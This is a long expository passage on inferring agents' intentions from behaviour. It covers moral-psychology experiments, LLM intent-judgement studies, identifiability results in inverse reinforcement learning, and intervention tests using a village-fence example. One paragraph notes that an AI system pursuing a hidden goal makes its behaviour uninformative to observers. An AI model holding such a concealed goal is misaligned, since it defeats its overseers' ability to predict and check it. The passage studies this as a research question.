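When throwing the switch saves five people and kills one, an observer can infer from the numbers alone that the agent probably meant well, because someone who wanted people to die could have left the trolley to kill the five. *Presumed Innocent?* (Levine, Mikhail and Leslie, 2018) tested whether people presume good intentions even without this clue.

In their first experiment, 169 adults read about a man who threw a switch, saving five people and killing one. One group read only what happened. A second group also read that he wanted to save the five, and a third that he wanted to kill the one. Everyone then chose one of two explanations for why he threw the switch: to save the five or to kill the one. The second experiment, with 165 adults, swapped the numbers so that the switch saved one person and killed five.

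The third experiment adapted the story for 133 children aged three to six. In the new version, Sally puts up a gate that stops a squirrel from eating five children's cookies, and the squirrel eats another child's cookie instead. The researchers asked whether Sally made that child sad on purpose. The table gives the percentage of participants who chose "to save" or, in the children's experiment, said that Sally did not do it on purpose.

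| Experiment | No stated intention | Stated good intention | Stated bad intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, five saved and one killed | 98% | 98% | 33% |
| Adults, one saved and five killed | 95% | 98% | 18% |
| Children, five cookies saved and one lost | 66% | 60% | 14% |

People who read nothing about the agent's intention answered much like those who read that the intention was good. The second experiment is the most informative, because a well-meaning person who only counted lives would have left the switch alone. In that experiment, 54 of the 57 adults told nothing about the intention still chose "to save".

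The two-way choice didn't let participants answer that the agent wanted both results or say how confident they were. If an observer thinks that 1% of people would want the five dead and would always throw the switch, a good intention is still the better guess as long as well-meaning people throw it slightly more than 1% of the time. So the experiments show which way people's prior leans but not how strong it is.

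They also raise a problem for the 2015 permissibility formula. In the second experiment, only 30% of the adults with no information about intent found the act permissible, although nearly all of them thought the agent meant well. The formula predicts 73% if we treat the 5% who saw an intention to kill as the probability of that intention. Under the formula, the act is impermissible mainly because the agent seems malicious, while these participants seem to have condemned it because more people died. Part of the gap may come from the questions, since Kleiman-Weiner's participants could say yes to both saving and killing. But a newcomer who used the formula to infer the reason for a scolding might conclude that the neighbors suspected malice when they only thought the driver had made a bad choice.

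The results support giving the learner a low prior probability of hostility, such as the 5% in the fence example. They also suggest that the neighbors will start with a low probability. After the first trip, the neighbors may assume the hostile driver was just going home and let him off. The newcomer shouldn't take this as evidence that the village allows deliberate damage.

The presumption may be weaker for the drivers. The trolley and cookie stories pair a good effect with a bad one, whereas saving 2 units of time benefits only the driver. The presumption may also vary between communities, since people who see deliberate harm more often might have a weaker one. Levine and colleagues note that most of the children lived in one New Jersey county and that participants generally came from stable, nonviolent homes. A learner would do better to estimate the prior for each community than to fix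 it in advance.

Joshua Knobe's finding that people readily call bad side effects intentional seems to conflict with this. Levine and her co-authors reply that the agents in those stories say openly that they don't care about the side effect, which gives people extra information about the agents' attitude. If they are right, the indifferent driver could lose the benefit of the doubt by saying that he didn't care about the fence.

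### Judging ill will from effort

People reading a story learn from the text which facts matter, but a neighbor watching a truck has to pick them out. In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) studied judgments made from watching by showing people animations of harm without telling them what the agent was thinking. Each clip contains an agent, another figure called the patient, and a fireball. The agent can see the fireball and is immune to it, while the patient can't see it and burns on contact.

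The model infers how much the agent wanted the harm from how hard the agent worked to bring it about. It starts from a simple equation, in which an agent's utility is the reward from an outcome minus the cost of the action:

U = R − C

A rational agent doesn't exert more effort than an outcome is worth to it, so an agent who makes a great effort to burn the patient must value the harm highly. Sosa and colleagues therefore assume that people condemn the agent in proportion to the total force it exerts toward the harm, excluding unrelated effort such as running in circles beforehand. An earlier theory by Iliev and colleagues linked blame directly to visible features, such as how far the agent traveled, with no inference about the agent's mind.

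In the third experiment, separate groups watched 20 clips and rated the agent's effort, its causal role, how responsible it was, and how bad it was. The table shows how strongly different predictors correlated with the ratings of responsibility and badness.

| Predictor | Badness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Causal role | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Effort and causal role | 0.94 | 0.95 |
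| Eight visible features | 0.94 | 0.96 |

Effort predicted how bad people judged someone to be, and adding causal role did not improve the prediction. Judgments of responsibility depended on both effort and causal role. A driver who tried hard to break the fence and failed would seem nearly as bad as one who succeeded, but less responsible for any damage.

The visible features fit just as well, but they were clearly worse at predicting judgments the researchers had held back. In the second experiment, across 17 clips, the features correlated with badness at 0.97, against 0.91 for effort and causal role, and both predicted held-back judgments about equally well. One crude feature, whether the agent moved at all, reached 0.92 on its own. People may well infer desires from effort, but it is hard to rule out that in simple animations they mostly react to movement.

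The third experiment's effort figures also depend on human judgment, because they use other participants' effort ratings. When the researchers instead calculated effort from the physics of each clip, its correlation with badness was only 0.72.

Even a perfect measure of effort would give only a minimum for how much the agent wanted the harm. Reversing into the fence three times shows that a driver wants it down, but a driver who flattens it in passing may want that just as much and not need to try. The agent can always see the fireball, so none of the clips shows a case like the unaware driver's.

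Effort also doesn't show what an agent is trying to achieve. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, used a game in which a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out. A blue agent can move boxes and intends either to help or to hinder red. In some scenes, blue pretends to help, for example by picking up a box in red's way and then leaving it there.

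An inverse planner's judgments of blue's intention correlated with people's at 0.93 when blue acted openly and 0.94 when it could deceive. In the first experiment, people's ratings of blue's intention and of whether it had made a difference together predicted how responsible they held blue for the result, with a correlation of 0.93. When the researchers replaced intention with effort, the correlation fell to 0.74. Blue sometimes works hard to stop red and fails, and people don't hold it responsible for red's success.

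These correlations can be high even when the errors are sizable, because they measure only whether two sets of answers rise and fall together. The planner's judgments of intention correlated with people's at 0.93, but were typically about 17 points away from them on a 100-point scale. Errors of that size matter to a learner who has to decide whether a given crushing would count as "on purpose".

In a third experiment, some participants watched blue hinder red twice in exactly the same way. Bayes' rule implies that the second round should make an observer surer of blue's intention, but these participants were more divided about it than people who saw only one round. Wu and colleagues call the result puzzling. If it holds more widely, a driver's second trip down the lane may do less to persuade the neighbors of the driver's intention than it would to persuade a Bayesian learner.

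Blue has no goal of its own, so it can never get in red's way while trying to do something else. The game has hostile and helpful agents, but no indifferent ones. Like the forked track, it tests whether a model can recognize ill will, but not whether it can recognize a side effect.

### Language models as judges of intent

A language model can judge intent directly from a written description, without a hand-built diagram or a planner. To find out whether it separates intended from foreseen harm, researchers need stories that change the causal role of the harm and little else. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* used GPT-4 to write such stories from a causal template. In one, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which residents can't use in the meantime. The template varies three things:

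- whether the harm is a means to the good result or a side effect
- whether the harm is avoidable or would happen anyway, for example because the city has ordered construction
- whether the agent causes the harm or fails to prevent someone else from causing it

Each story has eight versions. The researchers collected ratings of permissibility and intention for ten stories from 100 people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

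Whether the harm was avoidable affected people's permissibility ratings more than two and a half times as much as whether it was a means, and their intention ratings about 1.7 times as much. The counterfactual definition alone doesn't explain why avoidability should matter for a side effect, since the agent would have acted either way. Inverse planning offers an explanation. If a storm is about to flatten the fence anyway, a driver who wants it down gains nothing by taking the lane, so taking it is no evidence of hostility.

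Both language models broadly matched people, rating harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to prevent the harm made no clear difference for people or the models.

People usually found an act less permissible when they thought the agent intended the harm, and this link was weaker in both models. The two models' permissibility ratings correlated with each other at 0.63, but their intention ratings correlated at only 0.30. If a learner had used one of these models to label the drivers' intentions, switching to the other might have produced quite different labels, even where the models' permissibility ratings were similar.

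The test was also easier in some ways than judging a real driver. The Noor stories state that the renovation is "a means to" better facilities, so a model could respond to the phrase without working out the causal structure. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when writing the stories, so the researchers had to generate the two separately. They used only mild harms because severe ones can hide the effects of other factors.

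GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 are now several generations old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) covers much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but it compares their own decisions in moral dilemmas, rather than their judgments of intent, with human votes. It finds agreement of 62% to 88%. Adding a description of the consequences changed only a minority of decisions in most models. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, made the same choice with and without the description in 88% of 98 dilemmas.

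A model could agree with people about what to do and still be unable to tell what someone else intended. For example, it could agree that drivers should take the road but confuse the hostile driver with the indifferent one. A more direct test would describe only what each driver did, such as fitting a steel bar or hitting the fence again, and leave out phrases like "in order to" that reveal his purpose. It would then ask how likely it is that the driver meant to break the fence, and include cases like the first trip, where a confident answer would be a mistake.

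## When different intentions produce the same behavior

In the fence example, a second trip down the lane raised the probability that the driver was hostile from 6% to 66%. Observing more trips doesn't always help, because some drivers with different beliefs or goals would make the same choice on every trip. An observer could watch them for years without being able to tell them apart.

A hypothesis is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out from the alternatives. To see what happens when it isn't, we can write Bayes' rule in terms of odds. For two hypotheses H1 and H2,

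posterior odds = prior odds × P(data | H1) / P(data | H2)

If two hypotheses give every observation the same probability, the ratio of those probabilities is always 1, so the posterior odds between the hypotheses equal the prior odds no matter how much data arrives. The data may still make other hypotheses less probable.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if a learner must still pick one of the two, any method it uses has an error rate of at least 50% in at least one of the two possible worlds. Both worlds produce the same data, so the method's probability of picking a given answer is the same in both. The probabilities of the two answers add up to at most 1, so at least one of them is 50% or less, and the method is right at most half the time in the world where that answer is correct.

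### Drivers who always choose alike

Suppose the indifferent driver doesn't care about the fence at all, instead of slightly preferring to leave it standing as he has so far. Compare him with a driver who would count the damage as a loss of 5 units but never finds out about the fence, because he drives at night in a truck too heavy for him to feel the bump. Both drivers consider only how much time and fuel the lane saves, so they are equally likely to take it at every travel cost and for every β. If the observer starts with a 60% probability that the driver is unaware and 35% that he is indifferent, the odds are 12 to 7, and watching a thousand trips doesn't change them.

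The same thing can happen with less extreme drivers. Let p be the probability that the driver gives to there being a fence in the lane, and v the value he puts on breaking it, which is negative if he would mind. Then

advantage of the lane = saving + p × v

By watching how the driver responds to different travel costs, an observer can work out p × v, but not p or v separately. The product is zero for both the unaware driver (0 × −5) and the indifferent driver (1 × 0). Similarly, a driver who is certain about the fence and would mind a little (1 × −1) makes the same choices as one who thinks there is a 20% chance of a fence and would mind a lot (0.2 × −5).

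Whether this ambiguity matters depends on the norm. None of these four drivers wants the fence broken, so none of them breaks the rule "never crush a fence on purpose". If p × v is positive, the driver suspects that the fence is there and wants it broken. So a learner who knows the sign of p × v can apply this rule, as long as nothing else about the lane could attract the driver.

Under the *Criminal Damage Act 1971*, however, the indifferent driver commits an offence and the unaware driver does not. A court could not tell them apart from a record of their routes alone. The *Model Penal Code* would also distinguish the driver who was certain from the one who thought there was a 20% chance, since the first acts knowingly and the second at most recklessly.

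### Drivers who differ only in a narrow range

In other cases, two drivers would behave differently on some trips, but the observer sees only trips on which they behave the same. Suppose that both drivers always take the better route, but one values the crushed fence at +1 and the other at 0.

| Lane compared with road | Driver who values the damage at +1 | Driver who values it at 0 |
|---|---|---|
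| 2 units shorter | lane | lane |
| Half a unit shorter | lane | lane |
| Half a unit longer | lane | road |
| 2 units longer | road | road |

The two drivers choose differently only when the lane is longer by less than 1 unit. If the lane is always either 2 units shorter or 2 units longer, an observer can never tell which driver is which. Taking the lane when it is 2 units shorter shows only that v is at least −2, and avoiding it when it is 2 units longer shows only that v is at most 2. This ambiguity does affect the rule about purpose, because the first driver is glad to break the fence and the second is not.

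The observer would learn more if the drivers made mistakes. Under noisy-rational choice with β = 1, the first driver takes a lane that is 2 units shorter 95% of the time, and the second takes it 88% of the time. If a driver takes the lane on 95 trips out of 100, the odds that he values the damage rise by a factor of 17. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains why. An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best, but not by how much. A noisy-rational agent also reveals the size of the gap, because it makes fewer mistakes when the gap is larger.

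This works only if the observer knows how noisy the driver's choices are. A driver with v = 0 and β = 1.5 would also take the shorter lane 95% of the time. To tell the two drivers apart, the observer would need to see their choices when the lane is a different length. When it is 2 units longer than the alternative, the driver who likes breaking the fence takes it 27% of the time, and the less noisy driver who doesn't care about the fence takes it 5% of the time.

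Noise can also help reveal beliefs. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) analyzes experiments in which people weigh evidence and then choose between two options. Many different beliefs fit the same choices if people choose without noise, whereas noisy choices can identify their beliefs, provided the experiment includes cases in which one option is almost certain from the start. But noise doesn't help distinguish unaware drivers from indifferent ones, because both gain equally from the lane and so make the same mistakes equally often.

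### Many rewards fit one policy

The same ambiguity arises in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behavior over a series of decisions. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. They assumed that the agent plans perfectly and that the observer knows its whole policy and how the world responds to each action.

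Let R list the reward for being in each state, and let γ (gamma) be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much less the agent values a reward for each step it has to wait. P₁ is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the agent follows its policy, and Pₐ is the same table if it takes some other action a. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every a,

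(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The expression (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state, where I is the identity matrix. The condition therefore requires the agent's usual action to lead to states at least as valuable, on average, as those it could have reached instead.

If R is zero everywhere, the condition always holds, because every policy is optimal for an agent that cares about nothing. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell preferred ones under which the observed policy clearly beats the alternatives. They also added a penalty that favors rewards of zero in most states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. On the driver's first trip, such a penalty would favor the explanation that he cares only about time, since it doesn't have to assign the fence any value. The penalty works much like a presumption of innocence, but it is the researcher's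 choice and isn't supported by the data.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied noisy-rational agents that take their own future noise into account. Even if the observer knows the exact probability of every action in every state, any function v that assigns a value to each state is consistent with the agent's policy π. For each choice of v, exactly one reward function fits:

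f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ (lambda) is the amount of noise, equal to 1/β, and T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The proof is to substitute this reward into the agent's planning problem. The immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows then equals v(s) + λ log π(a | s). The agent's choice depends only on differences between actions, so v(s) cancels and the agent takes each action with its observed probability.

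Counting gives the same answer. If there are 10 states with 3 actions each, there are 30 unknown rewards. The three probabilities in each state have to add up to 1, so the policy supplies only 20 independent numbers. This leaves 10 unknowns, one for each state.

### Ambiguities that change the verdict

In practice, this freedom lets an observer move reward from one part of a journey to another. Suppose that the lane and the road now take equally long, and that a driver who has broken through the fence can only carry on home. All three of these drivers get 2 units more from the lane than from the road (ignoring the discount for such a short trip):

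| Driver | Value of breaking the fence | Value of the rest of the lane | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys the damage | 2 | 0 | intended |
| Enjoys the view beyond the fence | 0 | 2 | foreseen side effect |
| Enjoys the view but regrets the damage | −1 | 3 | foreseen side effect |

With β = 1, each of them takes the lane 88% of the time. Even an observer who knew this exact rate would not know whether the driver meant to break the fence. The observer can no longer use the rule for p × v to find out either, because something else about the lane could attract the driver.

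*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for whether an ambiguity matters. The ambiguity is harmless if any two reward functions that would produce the same data also give the same result for whatever the learner wants to compute from them. For someone learning a norm, that result is the verdict on the act.

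Adding 10 units to every outcome is harmless under this test because the driver still intends the same things. If we move the 2 units from breaking the fence to letting cattle onto the grass behind it, the damage changes from an end to a means. This is harmless for the rule about purpose, which covers both ends and means, although Bentham would have distinguished the two cases. If we move the 2 units to the view, the damage becomes a side effect and the verdict changes.

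Skalse and his co-authors found a second kind of ambiguity that arises when an action has uncertain results. The agent's choice depends only on the average reward it expects from the action. Suppose the truck hits the fence on half its trips down the lane. A driver who gets 4 units of reward from hitting it and nothing from missing expects an average of 2 units per trip. So does a driver who gets 2 units from the thrill of a tight squeeze, whether or not he hits anything. Only the first driver intends the damage, but both make the same choice.

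The two drivers no longer choose alike if the neighbor moves the fence back and the chance of a hit falls to 10%, because the first then expects 0.4 units and the second still expects 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that the prediction for the new situation could be almost anything. A third driver, who gains 17 units from hitting the fence and loses 13 by missing it, would also have expected 2 units before the move, but now he expects to lose 10. The old behavior determines only the average of two unknown rewards, one for a hit and one for a miss, so the learner can pick any value for the new expected reward and find rewards that produce it.

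If a learner only has to copy the driver's behavior in the same village, it mostly doesn't matter which intention explains that behavior, because any reward function that fits will produce the right routes. The learner needs more information to judge the driver.

Later papers have generalized these results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem about moving rewards to settings with continuous states and actions, such as a truck's exact position and steering angle. It also notes that rewards for things the agent never does are unconstrained.

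### When beliefs are unknown too

These theorems assume that the observer knows what the agent believes about the effects of its actions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns when the observer must also infer beliefs and the discount factor from behavior. Even with one reward in each state fixed as a reference point, a problem with three states and two actions has 22 unknowns, and the policy provides only three numbers from which to infer them.

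Economists usually deal with this by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. With enough data on what follows each action, the observer can then estimate those beliefs separately. But like the maze models, this approach rules out accidents caused by false beliefs, so an observer using it would mistake the unaware driver's ignorance for indifference.

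The opposite approach is to assume the goal and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win, and inferred from where they served how likely they thought each option was to work. Similarly, if a village could be sure that every driver would count a broken fence as a loss of 5 units, it could use p × v to infer how likely a driver thought it was that the fence was there. But that assumption would already rule out the hostile drivers the village is worried about.

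### Opposite goals and irrational agents

All of this still assumes that the observer knows how well the agent pursues its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent as a reward function R paired with a planner p, which is any procedure for turning a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and bad habits.

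Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any behavior. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed policy. For example, the hostile driver might want to protect fences but have a planner that sends him down the lane regardless.

An agent that tends to choose what it likes least can also behave like a rational agent with the opposite goals, if the two tendencies are equally strong. Suppose the hostile driver gets 4 units more from the lane than from the road. An anti-rational driver with the opposite goals wants the fence to stand and the trip to take longer, so he gets 4 units less from the lane, but he tends to pick the option he likes least. In the noisy-rational formula, this changes the sign of both β and the advantage. The probability depends only on their product, so the two drivers are equally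 likely to take the lane at every travel cost.

The verdicts on the two drivers differ. The hostile driver broke the fence on purpose. The anti-rational driver wanted the fence to stand but acted against his own goal, so under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition he didn't intend to take the lane.

Scientists often use Occam's razor, picking the simpler of two theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Turning the hostile driver's program into the anti-rational driver's takes little more than two minus signs, so the programs are about equally long. If a learner halved the prior probability for each extra bit of program, and the minus signs took 3 bits, the odds would be 8 to 1 in favor of the hostile driver. But these odds depend on the programming language.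 In a language built around minimizing instead of maximizing, the odds could favor the anti-rational driver, and no further observation would correct them.

They also argue that the simplest explanations of behavior are often useless. One is that the agent wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. Another is that it wants only to do exactly what it does. Both take barely more code than the behavior itself. A realistic account of a person, including their particular biases, would probably take more.

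This part of the argument is less convincing. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases is complicated, but so is their behavior, and the account could still be the shortest way to generate it. The same reasoning would also count against physical laws, since one could always replace them with a list of everything that happens. The point about opposite goals compares two programs of almost the same length, so it doesn't depend on this part of the argument.

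Few people would take the anti-rational driver seriously, but milder cases are familiar. A man who takes the lane every evening and always regrets it may secretly enjoy breaking the fence, or he may be stuck in a habit.

Opposite goals can also lead rational agents to the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting as if he has it. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and believe, based on his confidence, that he will.

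Similarly, a driver who wants to protect the fence may take the lane because he wrongly thinks the fence is beside the road. If he values the fence at 2 units and the lane saves 2 more, the lane is worth 4 units to him, as it is to the hostile driver. He will make the same choices as the hostile driver at every travel cost until he learns where the fence is. The sign of p × v would mislead an observer, because the formula leaves out the possibility that he thinks the fence is somewhere else.

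An observer who can look at the procedure Alice follows can tell her two strategies apart. In one, she estimates her chances from the cards, and in the other, from Bob's behavior. Inspecting an agent's program could therefore reveal its intentions when its actions don't, but only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for.

### Predicting choices in a new situation

The counterfactual test of intention requires predicting what the agent would do in a situation the observer may never have seen. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far behavior can support such predictions.

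Suppose that an agent maximizes its expected utility and that an observer can see this utility. Suppose also that the agent is "grounded", which means that it has correct beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer has watched it. The observer may still not know the agent's beliefs about other environments.

In the main example, an AI system chooses between a new treatment and an old one. Suppose 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range, and all of them recover with the new treatment but half recover with the old one. A hospital wants to use the system for patients on a second drug, which brings all their blood pressures into that range. Which treatment will the system choose for them?

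The data don't show how the other 60% would respond if their blood pressure changed. The system might believe that none of them would recover or that all would. It could expect the new treatment to work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of patients, and the old one for between 20% and 80%. The difference could range from 40 percentage points in favor of the old treatment to 80 in favor of the new one, so the observer can't predict the choice.

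If 90% of patients had been in that range all along, with the same recovery rates, the system would expect at least 90% to recover with the new treatment and at most 55% with the old one. Its choice would then be certain. Predictions are generally better when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Bellot and colleagues prove that no choice can be ruled out if the observer tells the system that something has changed but not what.

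The limits get wider when the assumptions are weaker. If the system's beliefs can be slightly wrong, the difference in the medical example could be anywhere from 55 points in favor of the old treatment to 88 in favor of the new one. If the system pursues a hidden goal that may have nothing to do with the utility the observer sees, its behavior provides no information about its choices in the new situation. The hostile driver's goals are hidden too, so applying the counterfactual test to him is harder than predicting the medical system.

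Two of the results concern fairness and harm. Here, a system intends to be fair if, in its own model of the world, changing a person's group would not change the expected outcome. This is narrower than the earlier definitions of intention. An observer can't see what would have happened to the same people in another group. If 70% of a group do well, the system might believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well in the other group. That range includes whatever rate is observed, so behavior alone can never show that the system intends to be unfair.

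Beliefs about harm are easier to determine. Here a decision harms someone if they would have been better off under a default decision. Suppose the default is to take the road, and storms destroy the fence on 10% of nights when the driver does so. When he takes the lane, the fence is destroyed on 50% of nights. A driver with correct beliefs must think that taking the lane causes the damage on between 40% and 50% of nights. If taking the lane always destroyed the fence, the figure would be exactly 90%.

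This result can't help an observer find out whether the driver knew about the fence, because it assumes that he is grounded, and a driver who doesn't know about the fence isn't. Any conclusion that he foresaw the harm comes mostly from that assumption.

### What extra assumptions can settle

People judge each other's intentions every day and often agree, so they must have some way of handling these ambiguities. One way is to assume that others are roughly rational. This rules out the anti-rational driver and lets the learner treat how often an agent makes a choice as evidence of how much the agent values it. But it doesn't help the learner distinguish the driver who enjoys the damage from the one who enjoys the view.

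The assumption can also lead to confident mistakes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of behavior are wrong in most applications. Suppose the indifferent driver from the earlier examples, who slightly prefers to leave the fence standing, takes the lane out of habit on five trips when it is 2 units longer. A noisy-rational model treats each trip as a fresh choice, so it counts what may be one repeated mistake as five pieces of evidence. Each trip multiplies the odds that he is hostile by about 10.5, and all five together multiply them by about 130,000.

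A learner can also use shared priors to choose between intentions that explain a behavior equally well. Observing the behavior doesn't change the relative odds of those intentions, so the learner's conclusion depends entirely on its prior. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must rely on common assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behavior, and that these assumptions can't come from observation alone. The presumption of good intentions that Levine and colleagues found may be one such assumption.

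For a newcomer learning a norm, though, agreeing with the neighbors may matter more than being right about the driver. Neighbors who watched only the truck can't tell an unaware driver from an indifferent one either. If they consistently scold one and excuse the other, they must be using something besides the route, such as what the driver told them or whether a hedge hid the fence. A newcomer whose priors are similar to theirs is more likely to guess whom they will scold. But Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, so priors from one village might fail in another.

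### What varied situations can settle

Observing an agent in more than one environment can provide information that more data from a single environment would not. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are often enough to identify the reward function up to a harmless constant, provided the agent has the same rewards in both and the observer knows how noisy the agent's choices are and how each environment works.

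In the proof, each environment leaves one unknown value for each state. Because the rewards are the same in both environments, the two versions of the formula for f must agree for every state and action. The resulting linear equations have only one solution, up to the constant, if the environments differ enough. The same result holds for two agents with the same rewards but different discount factors. But if the environments are nearly identical, small errors in estimating the agent's behavior can lead to large errors in the rewards.

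Varied environments can also reveal an agent's beliefs if the observer knows its utility. Richens and Everitt's *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, in almost all cases, an agent's best policies under a large enough set of changes to its environment determine its causal model of everything that affects its utility. The proof mixes two changes in different proportions and finds the point at which the agent switches actions, which shows how the agent compares the two actions. If a driver is known to count the fence as a loss of 5 units, and he switches to the road as soon as the lane saves less than 2, he must think there is a 40% chance that the fence is there. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a version for nearly optimal agents, in which the recovered model becomes more accurate as their mistakes get smaller.

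People with different outlooks can behave alike in many ordinary situations. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports almost perfect accuracy in inferring agents' motivations from their behavior in a navigation task, but less than 50% accuracy for their belief systems. Neutral behavior worked well enough throughout the task that agents never had to reveal their beliefs. The paper suggests asking agents to explain themselves, or putting them in situations where they have to compete or negotiate.

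No set of environments, however varied, can separate the hostile driver from an anti-rational driver with the opposite goals, because reversing both the goal and the planner gives the same choice everywhere. Only an assumption about rationality excludes the anti-rational driver. For the other pairs, the change in environment has to affect what distinguishes them. Cutting back the hedge would separate the unaware driver from the indifferent one, because the unaware driver cares about the fence and would start taking the road after seeing it, whereas longer roadworks would never separate them.

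## Using interventions and counterfactual tests to tell intentions apart

An intervention is a deliberate change to a situation, real or imagined, to see how an agent's behavior would change. An observer who can intervene doesn't have to wait for a trip that happens to reveal the agent's intention.

### A toll, a sign and a doomed fence

Suppose the village can intervene in three ways. It can charge a toll of 3 units on the lane, which makes the lane 1 unit worse than the road for anyone who only wants to get home. It can put up a sign warning drivers about the fence. Or it can guarantee the harm by announcing that a contractor will pull the fence down tonight whichever way the driver goes.

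With the same utilities as on the first trip and β = 1, the drivers take the lane with these probabilities:

| Situation | Hostile | Indifferent | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Toll | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Warning sign | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Fence coming down anyway | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Toll, and fence coming down anyway | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The toll identifies the hostile driver, because only he is likely to pay it. The unaware driver starts taking the road once there is a sign, which distinguishes him from the other two. The indifferent driver usually ignores the sign but avoids the toll, so identifying him requires both tests.

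Guaranteeing the harm makes all three drivers behave alike, because their choice of route no longer affects the fence. The change in each driver's behavior is what tells them apart. When there is a toll, the news about the contractor cuts the hostile driver's probability of taking the lane from 73% to 27%, because damaging the fence is no longer a reason to pay it. The indifferent driver's probability rises from 12% to 27%, because he no longer has a reason to spare the fence. The unaware driver's stays at 27%. In the formula from the previous section, the guarantee removes p × v from the advantage of the lane, so the direction of the change shows whether p × v is positive or negative.

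The toll matters because the lane normally saves the hostile driver 2 units, which is reason enough to take it. Without the toll, the guarantee lowers his probability of taking it only from 98% to 88%. An observer would need roughly a hundred trips of each kind to be confident of detecting that drop, compared with about 15 with the toll.

The guarantee can also distinguish between drivers who respond identically to every toll. When the lane and the road take equally long, a driver who enjoys the damage and one who enjoys the view beyond the fence both take the lane 88% of the time. If the fence is coming down anyway, the driver who enjoys the damage takes the lane only 50% of the time, while the one who enjoys the view still takes it 88% of the time.

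This test works only if the observer guarantees the outcome the driver wants, though. A driver who wants to wreck the fence himself gains nothing if a contractor does it, so he will carry on as before and look as if he only wanted to get home. The village could instead make the harm impossible, for example by fitting posts that spring back up. Then both this driver and one who only wanted the fence gone would lose interest.

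### Testing intention without knowing what the agent wants

Ward and colleagues turned this kind of test into a formal definition. Their definition of subjective intention, covered earlier, uses the agent's own beliefs and utilities. Behavioral intention needs neither. It uses a policy oracle, Γ (capital gamma), which gives the policy the agent would adopt after any change to its environment. Let M be a causal model of the real environment and π the policy the agent follows there. The agent behaviorally intends to cause the outcomes of the variables O if O is part (or all) of a minimal set Y for which

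Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M, with Y fixed as under π)

The observer guarantees the outcome that the agent's behavior would have brought about, then checks whether the agent does something else. As in the subjective definition, the guarantee can be limited to certain settings, such as those where a video app's user is awake.

Ward and colleagues prove that behavioral and subjective intention coincide under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning it chooses a policy with the highest expected utility after every possible change to the environment. It must also switch to the alternative policy unless its original policy is strictly better.

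To see why, suppose the agent switches from π to another policy when the observer fixes an outcome. The outcome now has the value π would have given it anyway, so π does as well as before. An optimal agent would switch only if the other policy now did at least as well, which is what subjective intention requires. Conversely, suppose another policy does at least as well once the outcome is fixed. If it does better, an optimal agent will switch. If the two policies tie, the agent might keep following π out of habit, but the second condition rules this out. The driver who enjoys the damage faces such a tie when the lane and the road take equally long. Once the contractor is on the way, neither route is better for him, and if he keeps taking the lane, the test will miss his intention.

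Robust optimality requires the agent to notice every change and understand its effects, which the unaware driver does not. It also excludes noisy-rational agents. The indifferent driver takes the lane 73% of the time normally and 88% of the time if the fence is coming down anyway. Because his policy changes, a literal reading of the definition implies that he intended the damage, when in fact he was slightly reluctant to cause it. A perfectly rational driver with the same values would take the lane every time in both situations, so the definition would correctly imply that he did not intend the damage. For real drivers, a learner should check whether guaranteeing the damage makes the action less likely, not just whether behavior changes.

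Checking every set of outcomes is also impractical because there are so many combinations, but a causal graph can shorten the list. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to something the agent values. Such a path shows only that the outcome would be intended under some combination of probabilities and utilities.

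### Coins, bananas and explosives

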